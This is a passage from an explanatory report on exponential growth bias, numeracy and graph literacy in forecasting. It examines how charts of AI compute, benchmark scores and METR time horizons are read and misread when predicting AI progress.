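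The reply shows that the question was logically complete, since someone who expected stagnation could choose "slow", but the options could still have influenced the answers. Testing this would require giving a random half of the panel a second version with a lower scenario. Without that comparison, the anchoring effect the critic suspects is plausible but unproven. The co-author said the institute was testing the panel for framing effects.

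The critic later objected, with better reason, that the institute had reported the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, although the panelists had predicted a share of votes. Experts who predict the same share can disagree about how likely most panelists are to choose the rapid scenario. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it, while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first sees no chance of a majority and the second sees a 23% chance.

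The co-author at first defended the word "probability", because predictions about other people's later judgements are an established way to score questions with no objective answer. By 2 December 2025, however, the Forecasting Research Institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the institute asked the panel directly about the timing of a rapid scenario in spring 2026.

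### Wording effects without a chart

The framing effects in these surveys came from the questions, not from how a chart presented a trend. The two groups of researchers, who answered 17 and 34 years, were asked different questions about the same milestone. Exponential growth bias may have affected both groups, but they were randomly assigned, so the bias is unlikely to have affected one much more than the other.

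The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is also far too large to come from reading two thresholds off an exponential chart. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles about 118 times in 69 years and grows by a factor of roughly 10^35. The difference between "every task" and "every occupation" can't sensibly be that large. The people who gave the later date must have assumed something other than steady exponential growth or interpreted the question differently.

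In the epidemic experiments, students underestimated growth less often when they had to give a date instead of a number of cases. AI researchers who are asked for a date also forecast faster progress. But the students knew the growth rate, while the AI researchers had to judge it for themselves, so the parallel doesn't show that fixed-probabilities questions are more accurate. Asking for a date may reduce arithmetic errors without improving the underlying belief.

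An experiment could measure both effects by randomly assigning people to a linear or a logarithmic chart and, independently, to a fixed-years or a fixed-probabilities question. Four groups would be enough to show whether the chart changes the date, whether the question does, and whether answers to the two questions agree more with one chart than with the other. Until someone runs this experiment, readers can infer little about the effect of forecasters' charts from a difference between two published timelines unless the forecasters answered the same question.

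## Do numerate people make better forecasts from growth data?

Many mistakes in extending a trend look like arithmetic errors, so numerate people should make fewer of them. Numeracy might reduce exponential growth bias, make people less sensitive to how information is presented, or improve their forecasts of real events. A person can have one of these advantages without the others. For example, a forecaster who calculates compound growth perfectly will still predict the wrong date if they choose the wrong doubling time.

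### What the tests ask

*Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012) introduced the four-question Berlin Numeracy Test. One question describes a town of 1,000 people, 500 of whom are in a choir. The choir has 100 men, and 300 of the 500 people outside it are men. Test-takers have to work out the probability that a randomly drawn man is in the choir. The town has 400 men and 100 of them are in the choir, so the answer is 25%. Someone who divides the 100 men by the 500 choir members gets 20% instead.

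The other questions are about dice and poisonous mushrooms. All four test probabilities and proportions, and none involves growth over time. A question in *The Numeric Understanding Measures (NUM)*, a newer set of tests, is closer to compound growth. A patient's cancer has a 10% chance of returning, and a medicine lowers that chance by 10%. Out of 100 such patients who take the medicine, the expected number whose cancer returns is nine, not zero. Compound growth also requires taking a percentage of the current quantity, but repeatedly, as the quantity changes.

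A study can miss an effect of numeracy if its numeracy test is too easy. Researchers long relied on an 11-question test from 2001. When Cokely and colleagues gave it to 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former students, the average score was 9.7. The same people averaged 1.6 out of 4 on the Berlin test. When nearly everyone does well on a test, researchers can't use it to tell whether the most numerate people forecast better than the rest. Cordes and colleagues found that business students misjudged compound interest despite high numeracy scores. This shows that basic numeracy isn't enough, but it provides little evidence about advanced numeracy.

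In *Graph Literacy*, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2011) developed a separate scale to measure how well people understand charts of medical information. In one of its 13 questions, people see two newspaper advertisements for treatments of a skin disease, each with a line graph of the treatment's effectiveness over time, and are asked which treatment brings a larger decrease in the percentage of sick patients. They can pick either treatment, or answer that the two are equal or that they can't say.

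*Using the Short Graph Literacy Scale to Predict Precursors of Health Behavior* (Okan, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 19.3% of a national sample in the United States and 15.5% of one in Germany answered this question correctly. Guessing would have produced 25%, so a wrong answer must have attracted many people. They probably had little trouble with line graphs in general. In a laboratory sample of 51 young adults in Germany, at least 94% answered each of the other four line-graph questions correctly, but only 37% answered this one correctly. The paper cites evidence that people with low graph literacy pay less attention to titles, axis labels and scales, and rely more on visual features such as the height of a bar.

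Numeracy and graph literacy overlap only partly. In the same small sample, scores on a four-question version of the graph scale correlated at 0.29 with basic numeracy and 0.38 with the Berlin test. Brockbank, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating convergence between two data visualization literacy assessments* that it is unclear how far different graph tests measure the same ability.

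### Numeracy and exponential growth bias

The clearest evidence that numeracy reduces the bias comes from credit card debt. Soll, Keeney and Larrick (2013), in *Consumer Misunderstanding of Credit Card Use, Payments, and Debt*, asked 543 adults to imagine owing $10,000 at 12% a year and paying a fixed amount each month. How many months would it take to clear the debt? This is a question about a date, since people know the threshold (zero) and have to work out the wait. If i is the monthly interest rate, A the debt and P the payment, the number of months is

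N = −ln(1 − i·A/P) / ln(1 + i)

With payments of $110, the debt takes 241 months, or about 20 years, to repay. In the first month, $100 covers the interest and only $10 reduces the debt. The amount that reduces the debt then grows by 1% each month, so it also grows exponentially, but from a very low start.

Soll and colleagues think that people first divide the debt by the payment, which gives 91 months, and then add something for interest. A fairly sophisticated person might add $1,200 of interest for each of those seven and a half years and get 173 months. That still leaves out the interest that builds up during the extra months.

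Of the 131 people who saw the $110 payment first, 88% gave too short a time. The table shows the researchers' statistical predictions for people with different scores on the 11-question numeracy test. The last column is for a second problem, in which someone owes $10,000 at 24% and pays $100 a month. That doesn't cover the interest, so the debt grows to $11,341 after a year.

| Numeracy score | Predicted estimate at $110 a month (correct: 241 months) | Chance of recognising that the second debt grows |
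|---|---|---|
| 6 (10th percentile) | 78 months | 29% |
| 9 (median) | 124 months | 46% |
| 11 (90th percentile) | 169 months | 59% |

The lowest of these estimates is shorter than the 91 months the debt would take to repay without interest. The highest is close to 173 months, which suggests that even people with perfect scores only partly account for interest.

Numeracy made no difference when the payment was $210 or more. At $410 a month, the debt takes 29 months to repay, and simple division gives 24. So numeracy helped only in the one case where compounding made a large difference to the repayment time. But people who ignore interest underestimate how long a debt will take to repay, whereas people who ignore compounding in a rising trend overestimate how long it will take to reach a threshold.

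More numerate people don't always get more answers right, even on closely related problems. In another experiment, Soll and colleagues showed 463 people a credit card statement for $10,602.58 and asked what monthly payment would clear the balance in three years. The answer is about $350 if the person stops using the card. With the kind of statement common before 2010, numeracy was unrelated to getting the right answer. Less numerate people underestimated the payment 54% of the time, and more numerate people overestimated it 58% of the time.

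A plausible explanation for the high answers is that people remembered the interest but forgot that it shrinks as the debt falls. Dividing the debt by 36 gives $294.52, and adding the first month's interest of $106.03 gives $400.55. About a quarter of the more numerate people who had to assume no further spending gave an answer within $15 of that total.

Other studies recorded schooling or field of study instead of testing numeracy, and their results are mixed. *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (McGowan, Lunn and Robertson, 2019) reports several experiments run in Dublin. In one, 96 adults were shown two people saving for retirement, one of whom started later than the other. Half estimated how much the later saver must contribute to end up with the same amount. The other half were told the later saver's contribution and estimated that person's starting age.

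| Study | What the researchers recorded | Relation to judgements of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Soll and colleagues | Score on a numeracy test | Smaller errors for high scorers, but only with the lowest payment |
| Ciccione and colleagues | Knowledge of mathematics | Less underestimation with more knowledge |
| Levy and Tasoff | Education | None |
| Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | Field of study, self-rated ability | Computer science students rated themselves higher but did not do significantly better before training |
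| McGowan and colleagues, amounts | University degree | None |
| McGowan and colleagues, starting ages | University degree | Less underestimation among graduates |

The contrast in the last two rows is weak evidence that education helps more with dates than with amounts. Fewer than 50 people did each task, and the working paper has not been peer reviewed. McGowan and colleagues also suspect that anchoring made the age task look easier than it was. People who stay too close to the first saver's contribution understate the growth of money, while those who stay too close to the first saver's starting age overstate it, which can hide the usual bias toward understating growth.

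The evidence for a benefit is stronger in studies that tested numerical or mathematical knowledge than in those that recorded education. This makes sense because people can earn a degree in law or literature without studying compound growth. Self-ratings are probably an even worse guide than education. Okan and colleagues warn that subjective measures of graph literacy may partly capture people's motivation and feelings instead of their ability.

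### When experts are right on average

Relevant expertise seems to remove the bias from a group's median estimate more reliably than from its members' individual estimates. McGowan and colleagues gave 39 people at an economics and psychology conference, almost all of them academic researchers, 30 seconds to estimate without a calculator what €1,000 becomes after 30 years at 5%. The median answer was €4,500, and the correct answer is €4,322.

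The middle half of the answers, however, ran from about €2,500 to €17,000. The lower figure is what someone would get by ignoring compounding. At 5% a year, the money reaches €2,500 after 19 years and €17,000 after 58, so even these experts would have disagreed by decades about when an investment reaches a given value.

Members of the public who had volunteered for a television programme about money did worse on a similar question. Their median estimate of what saving €1,000 a year at 5% would produce after 40 years was about a third of the correct €126,840. When the conference group estimated the same kind of savings over 30 years, their median was 8% too high. The two groups differed in much more than numeracy, and the conference group, as researchers in economic psychology, may have met such questions before.

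### Are numerate people less affected by presentation?

To show that numeracy protects people from framing, an experiment must vary the presentation and find that numerate people's answers change less than other people's. Better average performance by numerate people doesn't show this.

Okan and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 987 Germans and Americans read about health risks. Everyone received the numbers, and some also received a bar chart or a grid of icons. The table shows the share who understood the risk correctly.

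| Graph literacy | Numbers only | Numbers with a visual aid |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 40% |
| High | 42% | 74% |

Numerate people were much more accurate, but the visual aids did not help them significantly more or less than other people (p = 0.413). The aids did help people more if they had higher graph literacy (p = 0.003). In a representative American sample, García-Retamero, Galesic and Gigerenzer found that visual aids were most useful to people with low numeracy but high graph literacy. Numeracy may therefore play some role, but in both analyses people needed graph literacy to benefit fully from visual aids.

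Understanding a fixed risk is different from extending a trend. In the only comparable result for exponential growth, by contrast, Engler and colleagues found that their modified logarithmic chart improved forecasts regardless of people's graph literacy. A chart that is harder to misread may help everyone, rather than only those who can read a standard chart.

The credit card experiments come closer to testing numeracy and presentation together. The US CARD Act of 2009 required statements to print the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years. Among people who had to assume no further spending, the new statement raised the share of correct answers from 26% to 87%. It helped both more and less numerate people, but reduced overestimation more among the more numerate. This is not strictly a framing effect, because only the new statement contains the answer.

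A misleading number on the page affected people regardless of their numeracy. The new statement also gives the time needed to clear the debt with only minimum payments, which was 22 years in the example. That figure assumes the minimum payment falls as the debt shrinks. Soll and colleagues asked how long it would take to clear the debt by paying exactly $212 every month, the current minimum. The answer is just under six years, but 87% of those who saw the new statement answered 22 years. Only 7% correctly chose "less than 22 years", compared with 49% of those who saw the old statement.

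A trend chart can contain similar numbers, such as a doubling time or a projected date, that hold only under certain assumptions. The experiment suggests that numerate readers may also accept these numbers without checking the assumptions, but nobody seems to have tested this with a forecasting chart.

### When the numbers have political meaning

Numeracy could even make some presentation effects worse. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 Americans a table of invented results. In one version, 223 patients got better and 75 got worse with a skin cream, while 107 got better and 21 got worse without it. The right comparison is between proportions, although the number 223 stands out. With the cream 75% improved, and without it 84% did, so the cream did not help.

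In another version, the same numbers described crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. More numerate people were clearly better at interpreting the skin cream results. With the gun results, their advantage appeared mainly when the correct answer fit their political views, so liberals and conservatives disagreed most at high levels of numeracy. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy and argued that people make the effort to compare proportions when the easy answer is unwelcome.

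The finding that numeracy worsens political bias has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people's politics affected how they read such data, but did not find a stronger effect among more numerate people. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) also found little evidence that numeracy increases the bias. These results don't mean that numeracy protects against it.

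Politics can also be related to how people remember exponential growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, people underestimated the growth by 45.7%, guessing too many cases for the first three days and too few for the last two. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. The researchers did not measure numeracy, and the two groups may have followed different news, so the result isn't a test of motivated numeracy.

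### Does brief help work?

If numeracy tests mainly identify people who know when and how to compound, a short explanation might help others forecast as well as they do. In their second experiment, Lammers and colleagues told half of the participants that many people wrongly imagine cases growing by the same number each day, when US cases were doubling every three days. Those participants then remembered the past week's curve as steeper towards the end than the other half did, though still less steep than it had been.

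In the third experiment, participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then forecast the number 15 days later. One group gave the forecast directly, while the other first estimated the number at four intermediate points, three days apart, so that each step was one doubling. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher on average, or 2.7 times as high. That difference equals a little over four days of growth.

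Part of the improvement may come from careless answers. The German replication, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, reanalysed the American data and estimated that 10% to 15% of participants had not read the questions properly or had clicked at random. These answers were often far too high, so they raised the averages and made people look less biased than they were.

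The replication used students on introductory politics courses at a German university, most of whom had recently studied mathematics at school. They learned that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and estimated the number on 9 April without a calculator. The group that received help gave estimates 142% higher on average than the control group. The control group was still strongly biased in November 2020, after months of news about exponential growth. Recent schooling evidently did not prevent this bias, but the study did not test numeracy, so it could not show whether students who were better at mathematics made better estimates.

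It isn't clear which part of the help worked. The American participants all knew the doubling time, so the intermediate steps probably made the difference for them. In the German experiment, only the students who received help learned that they should double the number every three days, and they could also write down the intermediate results. The control group had to work out the doubling time from the two figures and then apply it five times.

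Other kinds of help may benefit educated people more. McGowan and colleagues let some participants practise for four minutes with a pension calculator that showed the cost of delay in euros. Participants then chose which of two savers would have more money at 65. The calculator more than halved the tendency to favour the saver who started later, but only among people with a degree. A version that showed how many years someone could delay had no effect. The difference between graduates and others came from an exploratory analysis, but it resembles the larger gains that computer science students made when Melnik-Leroy and colleagues explained logarithmic axes.

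A person can forecast when a trend will reach a threshold by writing down the date of each doubling until it gets there, which takes little numeracy.

### From correct arithmetic to accurate forecasts

Forecasters need more than numeracy to judge how long a growth rate will last. In the German experiment, a student who followed the instructions perfectly would have doubled 50,000 every three days and forecast 1.6 million US cases on 9 April 2020. The United States had 678,000 cases a week after that date, according to the figures that Fansher and colleagues used. The student's forecast would have been more than double the actual number because the growth was slowing.

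Forecasting tournaments measure this wider skill by scoring people's probabilities against what happens. A superforecaster is someone who has been highly accurate in these tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a tournament funded by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. After each season, the project gave the title to the most accurate 2% or so of its forecasters and grouped them into teams.

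*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) compared superforecasters with other participants in a forecasting tournament. Superforecasters scored higher on tests of numeracy, but they also scored higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, were more open to evidence against their own views, and worked harder at the task. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a related analysis of the tournament, found that people who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, and that frequent updating predicted accuracy much better than numeracy did.

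These are correlations, and the participants were volunteers who were mostly well educated. Numeracy would probably matter more in a group that included people who struggle with percentages. Frequent updating may also partly reflect interest and effort, so making people update more often might not make them as accurate as those who do so by choice.

The tournament questions were mainly about politics, conflict and economics, and most had answers within months. A good forecaster could do well on them without extending an exponential curve. The results therefore show that numeracy is part of general forecasting skill, but they don't show how much it helps someone predict a date from a chart.

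The Forecasting Research Institute has been developing forecasting proficiency tests, which use short tasks to identify accurate forecasters without waiting years for a track record. Such a test could include compound growth problems alongside ordinary numeracy questions. If people who solved the growth problems later gave more accurate dates for real trends than others of equal general ability, that would be much better evidence that numerate people forecast better from growth data than scores on the ordinary questions alone.

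## What do charts of AI compute, benchmark scores and task length invite readers to conclude?

Correct arithmetic does not help a forecaster who misunderstands what a chart measures. Four kinds of chart dominate discussions of AI progress, and a straight line means something different on each. METR's time horizon is plotted on both linear and logarithmic axes, so it has two rows in the table.

| Chart | Vertical axis | What a straight rising line means |
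|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Logarithmic, no upper limit | Compute multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Benchmark score | Linear, 0% to 100% | Models solve the same number of extra problems each year, until none are left |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Linear, no upper limit | The score gains the same number of points each year |
| Time horizon | Logarithmic, no upper limit | The horizon has a constant doubling time |
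| Time horizon | Linear, no upper limit | The horizon gains the same number of minutes each year |

### Compute and benchmark scores

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model. For leading models, it doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). At one doubling every 5.5 months, compute would double about 30 times in those 14 years, growing more than a billionfold.

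Compute is an input to capability, so a forecaster who uses a compute chart to predict when a capability will arrive has to estimate how much compute it needs. If that estimate is off by a factor of 100, the predicted date moves by 6.6 doublings, or about three years at the historical pace.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a model's score is usually the percentage it solves. Steady progress produces a curve rather than a straight line on a chart of these scores. Suppose all the problems take a person the same amount of time, and a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. By METR's success formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) then quadruple whenever the horizon grows fivefold. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the odds quadruple every ten months.

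| Months from the start | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, relative to the start | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 | 3,125 | 15,625 |
| Benchmark score | 1.5% | 6% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98.5% |

The horizon grows at a constant rate, but the score rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. A straight line through the first two scores reaches 80% after another 14 years, while the model reaches it in two and a half years. In month 40, someone who extends the latest gain would expect a perfect score within seven months, but the model never quite reaches one.

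Real scores have followed a similar path. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% in September on interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The best score was 0.5% when the foundation released the puzzles in March, and 30.2% in July. The odds of success grew roughly threefold a month in both periods, although a gain of 30 percentage points in four months followed by 32 in six weeks looks like a sudden acceleration. Three scores can't establish a law, but these are compatible with steady progress.

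The foundation also tested the model with OpenAI's software features for managing its context, and the model scored 99.9%. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. A chart that put the 99.9% next to the July score would show a jump of 70 points, partly caused by the change in test conditions.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The conditions changed here too, because the research organisation Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43.

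Near the top of the scale, a chart of scores can instead suggest that progress has nearly stopped. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. The last two scores alone could give a misleading impression because the test had little room left to show improvement.

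### The same two models on different charts

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that scores have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. On a linear axis, that is a gentle slope starting well above 100.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for converting the index into task length. Among the models METR has measured, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year is therefore about three doublings, so the same gentle slope means that the length of tasks models can handle grows about eightfold each year.

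The apparent gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) depends greatly on the measure used. The table's second row uses a test of general intelligence across ten areas of thinking, which O'Neill and colleagues cite.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 150 | 1.2 |
| Test across ten areas | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |
| 50% time horizon, METR's original tasks | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 26 |
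| 50% time horizon, METR's tasks of January 2026 | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61 |

None of these ratios measures how much better GPT-5 is in general. The ratio for the index is meaningless, because Epoch could add 100 points to every score without changing what the index shows. The last two rows differ mainly because the tasks changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that a new mix of tasks lowered its estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones.

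### "5000 times more capable"

O'Neill and colleagues fit an exponential curve to METR's 80% horizons, find a doubling time of about seven months and extend the curve to 2030. They conclude that AI will then be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. They add that it is not yet known whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

The arithmetic is correct. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which take a little over seven years at seven months each, and seven years after GPT-4's release is 2030. The weak step is converting task length, which METR measures, into capability, because a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't twice as capable in any general sense.

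If GPT-4's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than METR's two estimates of its 50% horizon, it was between 35 and 81 seconds. Multiplying that by the forecast's factor of 5,000 gives between 49 and 113 hours. The forecast is therefore of a model that can complete, four times out of five, well-defined software tasks that take a person one to three working weeks. Such a model would matter a great deal to software companies, but few readers would guess that "5000 times more capable" means this.

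The paper also includes a test across ten areas, and its results contradict the headline. If the 2030 model is 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5, then GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. But GPT-5 scored only about twice as high as GPT-4 on the test, and even a perfect score would be less than four times GPT-4's.

O'Neill and colleagues introduce their chart by warning that people expect linear change when growth is exponential. Laboratory evidence supports this warning. But correcting for this exponential growth bias requires compounding the right quantity, and they compounded task length and described the result as growth in capability.

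Lee makes a similar comparison more carefully. GPT-2 could complete tasks about two seconds long and GPT-5 tasks about three hours long, so he describes GPT-5's tasks as 5,400 times "harder", and the quotation marks are his. He applies the factor to the tasks and gives the two durations it comes from.

Another restatement turns the doubling time into a yearly multiple. *METR time horizons now 10x year* is a post on the forum LessWrong, published after METR's January 2026 update. Growing tenfold a year is the same as doubling every 3.6 months, but it sounds faster. The post calls the current rate "suggestive" of a median of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), although it also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Forecasting AGI from a growth rate requires a threshold task length that would count as AGI, which the horizon chart doesn't provide.

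### How far each choice moves a date

Even forecasters who use only task length have to make choices that change the date they forecast. The table uses a doubling time of 131 days, METR's estimate for the trend since 2023, except in rows that vary it. The first two rows start from Claude Opus 4.5 and end at a work-month of 167 hours.

| Choice | Range | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2024 (89 days) or since 2019 (196 days) | 442 or 974 days to a work-month | 17 months |
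| METR's January 2026 tasks or its original ones | 651 or 844 days to a work-month | 6 months |
| 50% or 80% success for Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 or 27 minutes | 15 months |
| Upper or lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 | 729 or 170 minutes | 9 months |
| Upper or lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 or 5 hours | 16 months |
| Software or visual computer use | Horizon 40 to 100 times shorter | 23 to 29 months |

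Together, these choices can move a forecast by more than three years, even when forecasters extend the same organisation's chart from the same model. A forecaster who starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 320 minutes and uses the fastest doubling time expects a horizon of one work-month in February 2027. One who starts from its 80% horizon of 27 minutes and uses the slowest doubling time expects it in June 2030.

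The 15-month gap between 50% and 80% success is about as long as the original paper's figures implied. Faster growth since then would by itself have shortened the gap, but the ratio between the two horizons has also grown. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost 11 times as long as its 80% horizon, compared with four to six times for earlier models. Part of this increase may come from the method. According to a note for METR by one of the original paper's main authors, the fitted success curve has only two parameters. If a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the whole curve flattens and crosses 80% at a shorter task length, so the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has improved on hard tasks.

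In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that the chart's 50% threshold makes progress look more alarming than it is. He points out that the 80% version has the same shape but much lower values, and that there is no data at 95% or 99%. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates but can't measure it. By the note's estimate, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very diverse tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

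The last row of the table matters most for anyone who treats the chart as a forecast of AI in general. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed widely. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, whereas models were far worse at using a computer by looking at the screen. According to the note, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

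The time a task takes also depends on how well the human worker knows the project. METR's times are closer to what a new hire or freelancer would need than to what someone familiar with the project would. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If task length doubles every 131 days, a tenfold difference equals about 14 months of growth.

### A ceiling that can look like a leap

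When models reach the limit of an ordinary benchmark, their scores bunch together below 100%. On METR's chart, by contrast, a model's estimated time horizon can jump, and its confidence interval widens, once the model solves most of the longest tasks. METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the horizon, and by that point few failures remain to set an upper limit.

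This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, although the hardest tasks took people only about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. At a doubling time of 131 days, going from 8 to 20 hours takes almost six months. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact.

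METR had tried to prevent this in January by increasing the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That reduced the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and used estimates for the others. Timing longer tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, assuming a programmer is available for that long.

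METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) acknowledged that, by March, results depended increasingly on how METR analysed the data. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A point above 16 hours shows that a model's abilities exceed what those tasks can reliably measure, but gives little indication of by how much.

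Marcus objects that only the 50% measure had reached its limit, and that the existing tasks could still distinguish between models at 80% or 95% success. He is right that the limit depends on the success rate, but switching to a stricter measure helps less with forecasting dates. The forecaster has to start again from a shorter task length, and METR has too few tasks to measure the strictest success rates.

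In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), for which it had added much longer tasks and others that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the update. The exponential trend continued on some capabilities, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

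Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that task length was doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and the tasks had changed, but they allow a rough check of earlier extrapolations. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, METR's three doubling times give a 40-hour horizon in August 2026, December 2026 or June 2027. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the faster rates were closer.

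Two published forecasts assumed slower growth. In April 2026, Lee wrote that doubling every six or seven months would bring week-long tasks some time in 2027. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an estimate from early 2026, when the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40. If the reported work week is right, the result was near the top of that range. The forecaster did extend the trend exponentially, and the error came largely from using too long a doubling time.

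### What people have read into METR's chart

Many readers have drawn conclusions that the chart can't support. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how people took the 2025 study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. According to the article, the study provides little information about AGI and is evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

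A year later, *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) was still correcting the belief that the chart measures how many jobs AI can take over. It quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR, who says people are "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. METR explains that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

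Some misreadings concern the definition of the horizon. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprinted New York Times article from 2026, describes it as the length of task an AI agent could complete "reliably", but the main chart uses a success rate of 50%. The article also introduces the measure with the question of how long agents can work before they get stuck, although the horizon measures how long a task takes humans.

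Readers can also misread the axis. A comment below Marcus's article about Claude Mythos Preview wrongly claims that linear progress looks exponential on a logarithmic scale, and that METR's data would show steady, incremental gains on a linear one. Linear progress actually flattens on a logarithmic axis, and METR's data rise much more steeply on a linear axis. One comment can't show how common this mistake is, but the experiments on axes suggest that many people have similar trouble.

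People who understand the chart can still draw different conclusions from it. The Star reports that METR's own researchers gave probabilities from less than 1% to around 10% that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, would start in 2026. They all knew how the chart worked, so they must have disagreed about something else, such as whether longer software tasks would lead to fully automated AI research.

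### Do the critics' objections change the date?

An objection to METR's method can concern the level of the time horizon, its doubling time, or how far it applies to other work. Errors in the level affect forecast dates the least.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), argue that the chart's vertical axis makes little sense because the same kind of task can take people very different amounts of time. The time needed to count words depends on the length of the passage, and Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" for years. They think one could assemble a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that gives GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds, and another that gives it 20 minutes. They conclude that nobody can make meaningful predictions from the chart.

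The note for METR acknowledges part of this. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but on one set of paid software jobs, price did not correlate with a model's success. The note describes the reason as unknown. So human time is not always a good measure of difficulty for AI.

But the conclusion about predictions is too strong. If a different set of tasks multiplied every model's horizon by 40, the doubling time would stay the same and the forecast date would move by 5.3 doublings, or 23 months at 131 days each. That uncertainty is serious for a forecast of next year but less so for a forecast of the 2030s. The objection is stronger if the choice of tasks favours old and new models differently. METR's revision shows that this can happen, since the new tasks reduced the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Marcus and Davis are also right that nobody can tell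 from the chart which task AI will master next.

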